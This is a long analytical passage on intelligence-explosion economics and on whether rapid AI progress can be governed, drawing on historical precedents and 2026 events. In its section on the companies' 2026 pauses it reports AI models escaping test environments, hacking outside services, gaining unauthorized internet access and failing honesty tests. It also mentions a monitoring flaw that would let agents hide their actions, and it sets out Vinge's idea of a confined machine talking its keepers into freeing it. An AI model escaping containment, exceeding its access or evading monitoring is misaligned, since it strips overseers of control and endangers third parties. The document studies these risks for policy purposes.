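dN/dt = (N/T)(1 − N/K)

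K is the ceiling on N, and T sets the pace of growth. When N reaches a tenth of the ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still nine-tenths of its starting value, and when N reaches half the ceiling, the rate is still half. Early data are therefore of very little use for estimating the ceiling.

If nobody can tell from the rising part of an S-curve where it will level off, nobody can say that AI is close to that level. Kurzweil argues that a new S-curve begins when an old one levels off. Verhulst's equation also never produces growth faster than an exponential, yet Yakovenko finds that the human population grew faster than exponentially from about 3000 BCE until 2000. Even people who know that growth must slow can get the timing wrong. Yakovenko's corrected curve has the population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030, but the actual population seems to have passed that figure already.

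World output followed an even steeper curve than population until about 1973, according to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012). The economist William Nordhaus asked whether computing might bring such growth back. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argued that the answer depends on how easily information and machines can replace other things, both in production and in what people buy. If the replacement is easy, computing takes over a growing share of the economy, and its rapid progress increasingly drives overall growth. Otherwise, the slow parts of the economy still determine how fast it grows, even as computing gets cheaper.

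Nordhaus looked for signs of the first case, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most were missing, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data end before today's AI systems came into use. His tests would also be slow to detect a software explosion, which could continue for some time inside a few companies before it changed national statistics. They are better suited to testing the broader claim that computing has already started runaway growth across the whole economy, and the results are evidence against that claim.

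### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

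Thorstad's most telling example is computing, the technology that is supposed to run away. He draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put ever more people and money into the work. Thorstad concedes that machines might be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, but he argues that any researcher would face the shortage of easy discoveries, because it is a feature of the problem.

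Thorstad then considers the two best-known philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion. In the first, the philosopher David Chalmers claims that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, whose abilities differed only slightly from an average person's but who designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. A skeptic can accept that progress was easy then but deny that it stays easy through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill in design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work.

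Nick Bostrom models the speed at which intelligence grows as "optimization power", the design effort weighted by its quality, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the machine supplies the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets singular growth by assuming that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, which makes the growth rate proportional to intelligence squared (p = 2). He justifies this with the history of computing, in which capacity doubled about every 18 months under what he supposes was roughly constant effort.

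Thorstad replies that research effort was not constant and that chip capacity is not intelligence. The first objection weakens the argument less than he suggests. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold. Each doubling took more effort, but the effort needed for one more unit of capacity, which is how Bostrom defines recalcitrance, still fell enormously. Replacing constant effort with Bloom's figures lowers p only from 2 to about 1.8.

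The second and more important correction is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, an intelligence explosion would require even faster growth in hardware or software.

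But the loop that economists model needs only more machine researchers, not more intelligent ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many there could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day, and a model uses about half a million tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that machines as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's models, which nobody yet knows.

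Thorstad's case is therefore strongest against the most ambitious version of the hypothesis, in which machines become as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" past current knowledge. Progress on that smaller scale could still overwhelm a legislature.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

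Whether diminishing returns would stop an explosion depends on the ratio r. In Jones's model, r is, in the long run, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

For chips, Bloom's figures imply that r is about five, since about 21 doublings of capacity took an eighteenfold rise in effort, or just over four doublings. That is well above the threshold of 1, even though chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues make clear that this figure overstates the case for an explosion, because Bloom's measure of effort includes laboratories and equipment as well as people. Machine researchers would add only labour, which achieves less on its own.

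In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate r for AI software in three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If these are right, full automation would make progress accelerate. But the uncertainty is large. Their 90 per cent probability ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

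Chan and colleagues average the estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that better software now doubles the efficiency of training every four and a half months. Each later doubling would then take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After eight or nine doublings, or about a year and a half, software would be several hundred times more efficient and progress would be ten times as fast as today.

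A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles their output, whereas Jones's λ is at most 1. The forecast is sensitive to λ because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes almost two years. The forecast still includes an explosion, but its date shouldn't be taken too seriously.

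Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the true r could be lower. The historical data come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and some of the gains that researchers credit to better software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r might fall. Ho and Whitfill also measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth the models are now supposed to describe.

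Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, and they count researchers without allowing for gains in their ability. Many mediocre scientists may never equal one genius, in which case gains in ability would contribute more than the model assumes. Chan and colleagues also stress that r must eventually fall below 1 because computing has physical limits. The estimates make an explosion a serious possibility, but they are too weak to make it the expected outcome.

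### Waiting for chips, data and training runs

The estimates of r leave out everything that research needs besides researchers. Thorstad uses an illustration from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues to show why this matters. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process become instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as it was, the whole process is only ten times faster.

Experiments may be the slow step in AI research, because they need chips that a software explosion would not supply. If a laboratory gained a million researchers but no chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading AI laboratories to test whether labour can replace computing power when computing power is scarce. Their two models gave opposite answers. In the first, the two replace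 each other easily, so the bottleneck is mild. The second assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, which makes extra labour of little use without more chips.

According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if the second assumption holds. In that case, more efficient algorithms would not help. They would reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but they would also make the largest models bigger, and the experiments would have to grow to match. It is unclear whether the assumption holds. Small experiments sometimes mislead researchers about what works at large scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from some very small ones, and a large AI workforce might learn to do it better.

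Data could also run short, because the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have worked around this shortage by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because a machine can change a program and quickly test whether it runs better, but it suits biology much less.

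Training time also sets a minimum for the time between model generations, unless developers find a way round it. They can keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or use more efficient methods to shorten training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach could go. There are also no data on which research tasks will take longest to automate. Tom Davidson and fellow economists have shown only that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, overcome the delays such tasks cause.

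Many of these obstacles would limit an explosion without preventing the speed-up that worries governments.

### Experiments that intelligence cannot hurry

Even a brilliant chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) tried to work out how much this waiting matters. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer, where much of the work involves waiting for experiments.

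In his simulation, an agent tries out ideas one at a time and keeps those that improve its position. The ideas include 100 real discoveries mixed in with useless ones. The value of each discovery can depend on the others, and some become available only after the agent has made earlier ones. Intelligence is the probability that the agent picks the most productive idea available instead of choosing at random. It is 0.1 for a regular agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. Every test takes the same time no matter who runs it.

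This gives a formula for how much faster the cleverer agent finds its next success. If h is the higher intelligence, l the lower, and q the share of available ideas that would work, the advantage is

(h + (1 − h)q) / (l + (1 − l)q)

If one idea in ten would work, the superintelligent agent succeeds in 91 per cent of its tests, about 4.8 times the regular agent's rate of 19 per cent. If only one idea in a hundred would work, the ratio rises to 8.3. However hard the problem is, this ratio can never exceed h/l, which is 9.

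Luuk ran six scenarios at five levels of intelligence, a hundred times each. A test took one unit of time in the digital scenarios and a hundred in the physical ones. The superintelligent agent was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the regular one. It gained least where the agents already knew most of what they needed and there were no useless ideas to avoid. An agent that always chose the best idea wasted no tests, but the necessary ones took just as long, so it still needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

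Two of the scenarios added required authorization for ten of the discoveries, which cut the superintelligent agent's advantage in the digital world from 8.6 to 2.8. Such an agent wastes little time on failed tests, so waiting for permission takes up a larger share of its schedule.

The ceiling of 9 follows from the scores Luuk chose for the two agents. If he had given the regular agent a score of 0.001, the ceiling would have been 900, and nobody knows what score a human scientist deserves. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect machine labour to speed up science by running many tests at once, inventing quicker tests and replacing tests with simulations, but Luuk's agents can't do any of these. His argument still supports the more modest point that a discovery that depends on a slow experiment takes at least as long as the experiment.

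That point applies mainly to what happens after an explosion, when machines try to turn their abilities into new drugs, materials or weapons. Luuk accepts that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error. AI software research is mostly digital, although a three-month training run resembles one of his physical experiments.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main limits on the pace of AI lie outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of a method from the products that companies build with it and from the adoption of those products by people and institutions. Adoption moves only as fast as organizations change their habits, rules and training. Electric motors did little for factories at first because owners put them where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades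 later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

If they are right, a sudden jump in AI capabilities would not cause an equally sudden jump in AI's effects on society. Chan and colleagues partly agree, accepting that even superhuman systems may not speed up technology very much because running experiments, setting up supply chains and complying with regulations take time.

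AI companies are the exception to slow adoption, and the feedback loop operates inside them. They know their own systems better than any customer does, the work is digital and easy to measure, and whoever automates it first gains an advantage over competitors. A hospital that takes ten years to change its procedures does not delay a laboratory that adopts its own new model the day it is ready. Slow adoption elsewhere is a good reason to expect AI's public effects to arrive gradually, but a weak reason to expect the research to progress gradually. It could also leave governments unaware of how far the laboratories had got.

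### What the measurements show

The most direct evidence about the feedback loop comes from the AI companies. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Chan and colleagues, summarizing Anthropic's figures, report that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that share, and no outsider has checked them.

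These figures measure how much of the work machines do, not how fast the work advances. Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This gap is roughly what one would expect from the bottleneck argument. If writing code took up half of a project and became instantaneous, the project would go only twice as fast, and in practice people still have to specify the code, check it and wait for the results. At least one study found that AI tools slowed programmers down, as Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*. At their workshop, however, a successful machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

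Outside organizations measure what the systems can do. METR, a research institute that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues note that, if the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that would take a person several months.

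However, METR's current tasks have nearly reached the limit of what they can measure. METR estimated the time horizon of the best model it tested in spring 2026 at 16 hours or more, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. A forecast that starts from 16 hours in March 2026 therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, models would handle tasks of about six weeks by mid-2028. They would handle tasks of about ten months if it doubles every four months, and about four years if it doubles every three.

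The drop in doubling time from seven months to three is real acceleration, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause. In the growth equation, a larger k shortens the doubling time just as a p above 1 does. Developers were spending far more on computing power in those years, and they had found better ways to train models on problems with checkable answers. If AI's help with research were causing the acceleration, the doubling time should keep shrinking as that help increases. METR's tests are near their ceiling, so it is hard to tell whether the doubling time has kept shrinking.

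A second measure, the Capabilities Index from the research organization Epoch AI, looks steadier. It combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Progress Has Sped Up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Its September 2026 update puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The pace changed once and then stayed nearly constant for two years, while machines took over most of the programming at Anthropic.

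This may be the best evidence the sceptics have, because a strong feedback loop should have bent the line upwards by now. But a straight line on the index may hide exponential growth in something else, as a straight line of chess ratings does. Also, nobody knows what the line would have looked like without AI's help. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress may have needed machine labour just to stay steady, as progress in chips once needed a growing number of engineers.

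In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems could keep accelerating progress without growth in the human workforce or the supply of chips. A software explosion requires this. Chan and colleagues read the work as showing that productivity gains from automation are still too small for such an explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the required level. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how AI companies divide their spending between people, chips for experiments and chips that run machine researchers. The companies don't publish this.

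Even those figures might not settle the dispute. In July 2025, Toner and colleagues held a closed workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards very advanced systems or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Nearly all could agree that an explosion was possible, but they started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data could fit both forecasts. Someone who thinks coding is the main obstacle will see 80 per cent automation as the start of the explosion, while someone who thinks the obstacle is knowing which experiment to run next will see it as a better programming tool.

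## The view that runaway progress cannot be governed

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion have concluded that governments could do nothing about it, though nobody has shown that one will happen. They rely on two arguments. The argument from competition is that anyone who gives up a valuable technology leaves it to a rival, so no ban can last. The argument from speed is that a technology will have changed by the time a government has understood it and written rules for it. Either could be true without the other, since a ban that every state agreed to would end the rivalry but might come too late, while a government that could pass laws overnight would still have rivals abroad.

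Both arguments make claims about how states, companies and scientists behave, and all three have had to deal with dangerous technologies before.

### Why rivals might defeat any ban

The best-known version of the argument from competition is in Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

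The view that runaway progress cannot be governed rests on three assumptions: that an advance gives its owner an edge over everyone who lacks it, that no law binds every competitor, and that at least one competitor beyond the law wants the edge more than it fears the danger. If all three hold, a ban may delay an advance and change who makes it, but won't prevent it.

The assumption about fear is doubtful when the danger also threatens the builder. Suppose two states can each build a machine or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build even though both would prefer that neither did. But if each would hold back as long as it was sure the other would too, inspectors who can provide that assurance may be enough to make a ban last. Vinge in effect treats automation as a prisoner's dilemma. That is plausible for most individual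 advances, which are profitable and fairly safe, but much less plausible for a machine that its builders expect to lose control of.

Developers may not know which advance is the dangerous one. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting some settings. A series of steps that each look worth taking could then lead to a result that none of the competitors wanted.

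Vinge also applied the argument to safety measures. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines or building rules into them. Vinge thought confinement would fail because a machine that ran a million times faster than its keepers would have nearly two years to think during each of their minutes. It could give them "helpful advice" that also set it free. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. If he was right, competition undermines safety rules as well as bans. But this depends on how much a given rule reduces a machine's ability, which Vinge did not try to estimate.

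He thought people could still have some influence. He wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, and that people are free to set the initial conditions. He recommended more work on linking people with computers, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

### Von Neumann's objection to prohibition

The argument predates Vinge's work. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine, von Neumann (1955) claimed that the world was running out of room for its technology. He argued that since the eighteenth century, faster machines and communications had done little to shorten political and economic processes, because people still reacted at the same speed. Instead, operations had grown larger, as had the states and companies that ran them, and this expansion had absorbed the tensions that technology created. By 1955, a single operation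 could affect the whole Earth, and no further expansion was possible.

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, he also rejected the prohibition of especially dangerous technologies, which he called a "pseudosolution". He argued that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that nobody can separate them for long. Governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps five years, whereas a ban would have to last. Breaking the ban would also bring military advantages, so somebody would have to enforce it worldwide. An authority able to do that would have to be so powerful and perfect that it could exist only if states had already settled their conflicts. Finally, he thought prohibition contrary to the whole spirit of the industrial age. People would accept it only after the disasters it was supposed to prevent, and even two world wars had not disillusioned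 them enough.

The point about enforcement is a serious objection to a world authority, the highest of the four grades of central oversight, but it is less convincing against weaker arrangements. No world authority has controlled nuclear weapons, yet only nine states have them today, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and pressure from allies have slowed the spread of these weapons without first ending international conflict. Uranium and plutonium are hard to produce and fairly easy to detect, which helped these efforts.

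People often quote the essay's line "For progress there is no cure." In context, von Neumann meant that no single measure could make technology permanently safe. He recommended eliminating war as an instrument of policy and developing new political institutions, and in the meantime making a long sequence of small, correct decisions. In the closing passage, which the Institute for Advanced Study has reprinted, he also warned that most early guesses about a technology's social effects turn out to be wrong. He made such a mistake himself when he expected large-scale control of the climate within a few decades.

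### Joy and Kurzweil on giving up technology

Forty-five years later, Bill Joy argued for the kind of restraint that von Neumann had dismissed. A conversation with Kurzweil had alarmed Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* (2000), he warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Their products might be able to copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread without limit. Joy thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", meaning limits on the development of the most dangerous technologies and even on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

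Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons, which was followed by the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. According to Joy, the Americans reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so by developing them the United States would arm its own enemies. This is an exception to Vinge's argument, because the leading power sometimes gains more from restraint than from an advance that would soon make much weaker rivals its equals.

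The same treaty also provides some of the best evidence for Vinge's view. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited a programme that broke the treaty. The treaty had no inspectors who might have found the programme earlier.

Joy knew that checking compliance would be the hard part. He thought this had been simpler in 1945, when governments ran the nuclear laboratories and instruments could detect radioactivity. By the time he wrote, companies were developing the new technologies, and commercial work on them looked much like military work. He accepted that inspectors would need to intrude on privacy and trade secrets on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of ethics and report violations. He also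 pointed out that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely and don't have to be mined. This is only partly true of AI. A thief can copy a trained model like any other file, but training a leading one takes a great many specialized chips.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He replied that nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller parts that runs through all of technology, so no one could stop it by cancelling a single project. He argued that abandoning whole fields would deny treatment to people with cancer and other diseases, and would be "economic suicide" for any company or nation that tried it. It would also drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise.

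The charge of economic suicide applies to a country that stops alone. If all countries stopped together, they would all lose the benefits, but none would fall behind. The argument about underground work is strong for anything a college laboratory could make, the case that worried both men. It is weaker for technologies that need huge, conspicuous sites, although a state could still run one in secret.

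Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a proposed guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked the idea of making self-copying machines fetch their instructions from a secure central server, so that they could not multiply without permission. He wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted surveillance as well. The two men therefore disagreed about how much to give up, but neither thought governance was hopeless.

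Kurzweil used the computer virus as his test case. He argued that defences had kept pace with viruses well enough to keep the damage below a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit from computers and networks, and he expected people to respond far more vigorously to anything deadly. But programmers learned to defend against viruses by surviving a great many attacks. This kind of learning is no help if people cannot recover from the first serious failure, as Joy feared with machines that copy themselves.

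Any selective ban also requires someone to judge in advance which technologies are too dangerous. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, thought nobody could do this. In a reply to Joy excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had on balance been good or bad for society. He argued that if people can't answer that with decades of hindsight, they can't judge technologies that don't exist yet.

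### The Collingridge dilemma

Dertouzos had described half of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses rely on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Governments can still control an entrenched technology, especially if substitutes exist, as they did with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers introduced these gases around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous chemicals in refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. By then, makers of refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all relied on them. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the ozone layer is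 slowly recovering. But more than forty years passed before anyone saw the danger, and governments took another thirteen to act together.

Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. Since people will make mistakes about new technologies, he advised them to prefer technologies whose faults show up early and are easy to correct, and to avoid depending on a single technology.

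Acceleration makes the dilemma worse if it speeds up the entrenchment of a technology more than the discovery of its harms. A drug that causes cancer after twenty years will still take twenty years to do so, however quickly doctors adopt it. But some harms show up faster when more people use a technology, and better tools may reveal others before release.

### The arithmetic of the pacing problem

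The pacing problem arises because governments take time to act. Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if they acted instantly, since they would still lack knowledge of a technology's effects. The term "pacing problem" became common in legal scholarship partly through *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert.

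A simple formula shows how large the gap could become. Suppose a rule takes L months from first draft to enforcement, and the ability of AI systems doubles every D months. Then L/D doublings take place in the meantime, and the finished rule applies to systems that are

2^(L/D)

times as able as those its drafters knew. Measured doubling times for the length of task that AI models can complete include seven months and about four months.

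| Time to make the rule | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period, so a moderate acceleration in the technology can turn a manageable gap into a very large one. But legislators can offset the acceleration by working proportionally faster. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, they can hold the gap at 11 times by finishing the rule in just under 14 months instead of 24. If growth is super-exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking while they work, and the formula underestimates the gap.

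The formula measures ability, not danger. A model that can complete a task 11 times as long isn't necessarily 11 times as harmful, because its effects also depend on how many people use it and for what.

The view also assumes that all rules go out of date equally fast. A law that lists forbidden techniques, or that applies only above a fixed amount of computing power, may be out of date by the time it takes effect. But a law that makes developers pay for the damage their systems cause would apply just as well to a system 64 times as capable, provided that courts can trace the damage and the developer can pay for it. Legislators can also set a general duty and let an agency update the details, so that only the first version of a rule takes two years.

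The formula also leaves out foresight. If legislators knew in 2026 what systems would be able to do in 2028, they could write the rule for those systems from the start, and the size of the gap would matter much less.

Finally, the formula takes the doubling time as given, though some rules can change it. If a regulator can block the training or release of a new system until it passes certain tests, ability can't get far ahead of the tests, at least among developers who obey. Whether all developers would obey again depends on competition.

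### Allenby on overloaded institutions

Quicker legislation might not help if institutions can no longer tell what is happening. Allenby (2021), in *Governance In The Time Of The Technological Singularity*, argues that people, governments and whole cultures are all ways of processing information. In his view, the amount they had to process used to grow roughly linearly, and they "break" when it grows exponentially.

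According to Allenby, careful thought takes time and energy, so people with too much to take in rely on emotion, quick rules of thumb and the opinions of their own group. They do this to protect themselves, not because they are stupid or wicked. Foreign governments and domestic interests then exploit the habit with targeted propaganda. Democratic government relies on the assumption that citizens can reason together about shared facts, and Allenby thinks this assumption is failing. He also considers the First Amendment's protection of free speech obsolete, because it restrains the government while private platforms decide who is heard.

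Allenby treats the Singularity as a scenario to think through rather than a forecast. But he lists signs that might mark its beginning, such as accelerating technology, failing institutions and a retreat into simple stories, and finds all of them present in 2021.

His evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. The chart he relies on shows the total volume of information, most of which no institution needs to read. A ministry can regulate video platforms without watching every video. Political division and distrust have many other possible causes, and he gives no way to distinguish them from overload. Some institutions had performed unusually well just before he wrote. British regulators authorized a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. They did this partly by reviewing trial results as they arrived instead of waiting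 for the complete set.

He does identify a weakness in any plan that only asks governments to move faster. A legislature whose members disagree about basic facts may pass a bad law quickly or no law at all. Artificial intelligence could also remove a limit that von Neumann took for granted, the speed at which people react. When machines make the decisions, events can unfold faster than any official can follow.

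### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for resistance to antibiotics, might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, but to keep the ban on the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for all the work it paid for.

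This is evidence against both arguments. Competing laboratories gave up experiments that could have made careers, and as far as anyone knows they kept to the pause. They did so before any accident, although von Neumann had thought only disaster could persuade people to accept such restraint. The rules took 23 months from the letter to publication, about as long as the two-year law in the table, but because of the pause, the riskiest work did not go ahead before they were published.

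But the conditions were favourable. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and most of the American ones depended on a single funder that could withdraw their grants. The biotechnology industry hardly existed. The scientists also asked for a few months' delay so that research could continue safely, which is much easier to accept than a permanent ban. When the feared diseases did not appear, the authorities relaxed the rules.

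The restraint also did not extend to the Soviet Union, which in the same years was setting up a secret military programme to apply the new genetics to weapons. Scientists who published their work and depended on one another's good opinion stopped when their colleagues asked them to, but the Soviet programme answered only to its own government and carried on.

### The companies' pauses in 2026

In 2026, two of the leading AI companies interrupted some of their own work, even though the argument from competition should hold for AI companies if it holds anywhere. They have much more money at stake than the biologists had, and several governments regard AI as a strategic technology.

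In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Smaller runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer. In an August post, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

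In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI barred internet access during training and set teams of AI agents to search for ways out. After breaches by its own models, Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external tests of their hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

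OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI still cited the model as an example of one it was holding back and acknowledged that its new requirements slowed its releases.

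These decisions refute the crudest form of the argument, in which no competitor ever stops. They are weaker evidence against Vinge's argument, which concerns restraint that makes a company lose its advantage over rivals. Each decision followed an incident or a failed test, the training pauses lasted only weeks, and the companies themselves decided when to start again. A model that attacks other businesses or deceives its users is also a bad product, so caution largely served the companies' commercial interests.

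Anthropic's change of policy in February is a better test. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge from the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy is very close to Vinge's reasoning. It is also consistent with the pauses later in the year, because a company may stop for a few weeks to repair a fault and still refuse an open-ended halt that would let others overtake it.

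Self-restraint also leaves the decision with people who have a stake in the result. OpenAI's post describes reviews by its own Safety Advisory Group and by a committee of its foundation's board. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Neither group had the power to make the company stop.

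### What governments did

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious law so far, and its timetable supports the argument that AI advances too fast for governments to regulate. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the duties on makers of those models began a year later. Many of the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these to December 2027 and August 2028.

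Even the earlier of the two dates is 79 months after the proposal. With a doubling time of seven months, the formula implies that systems would by then be about 2,500 times as capable as those of April 2021. A detailed rule can become badly outdated in that time, but the figure overstates the failure because legislators noticed the new models and changed the bill. The resulting duties began 32 months after ChatGPT appeared.

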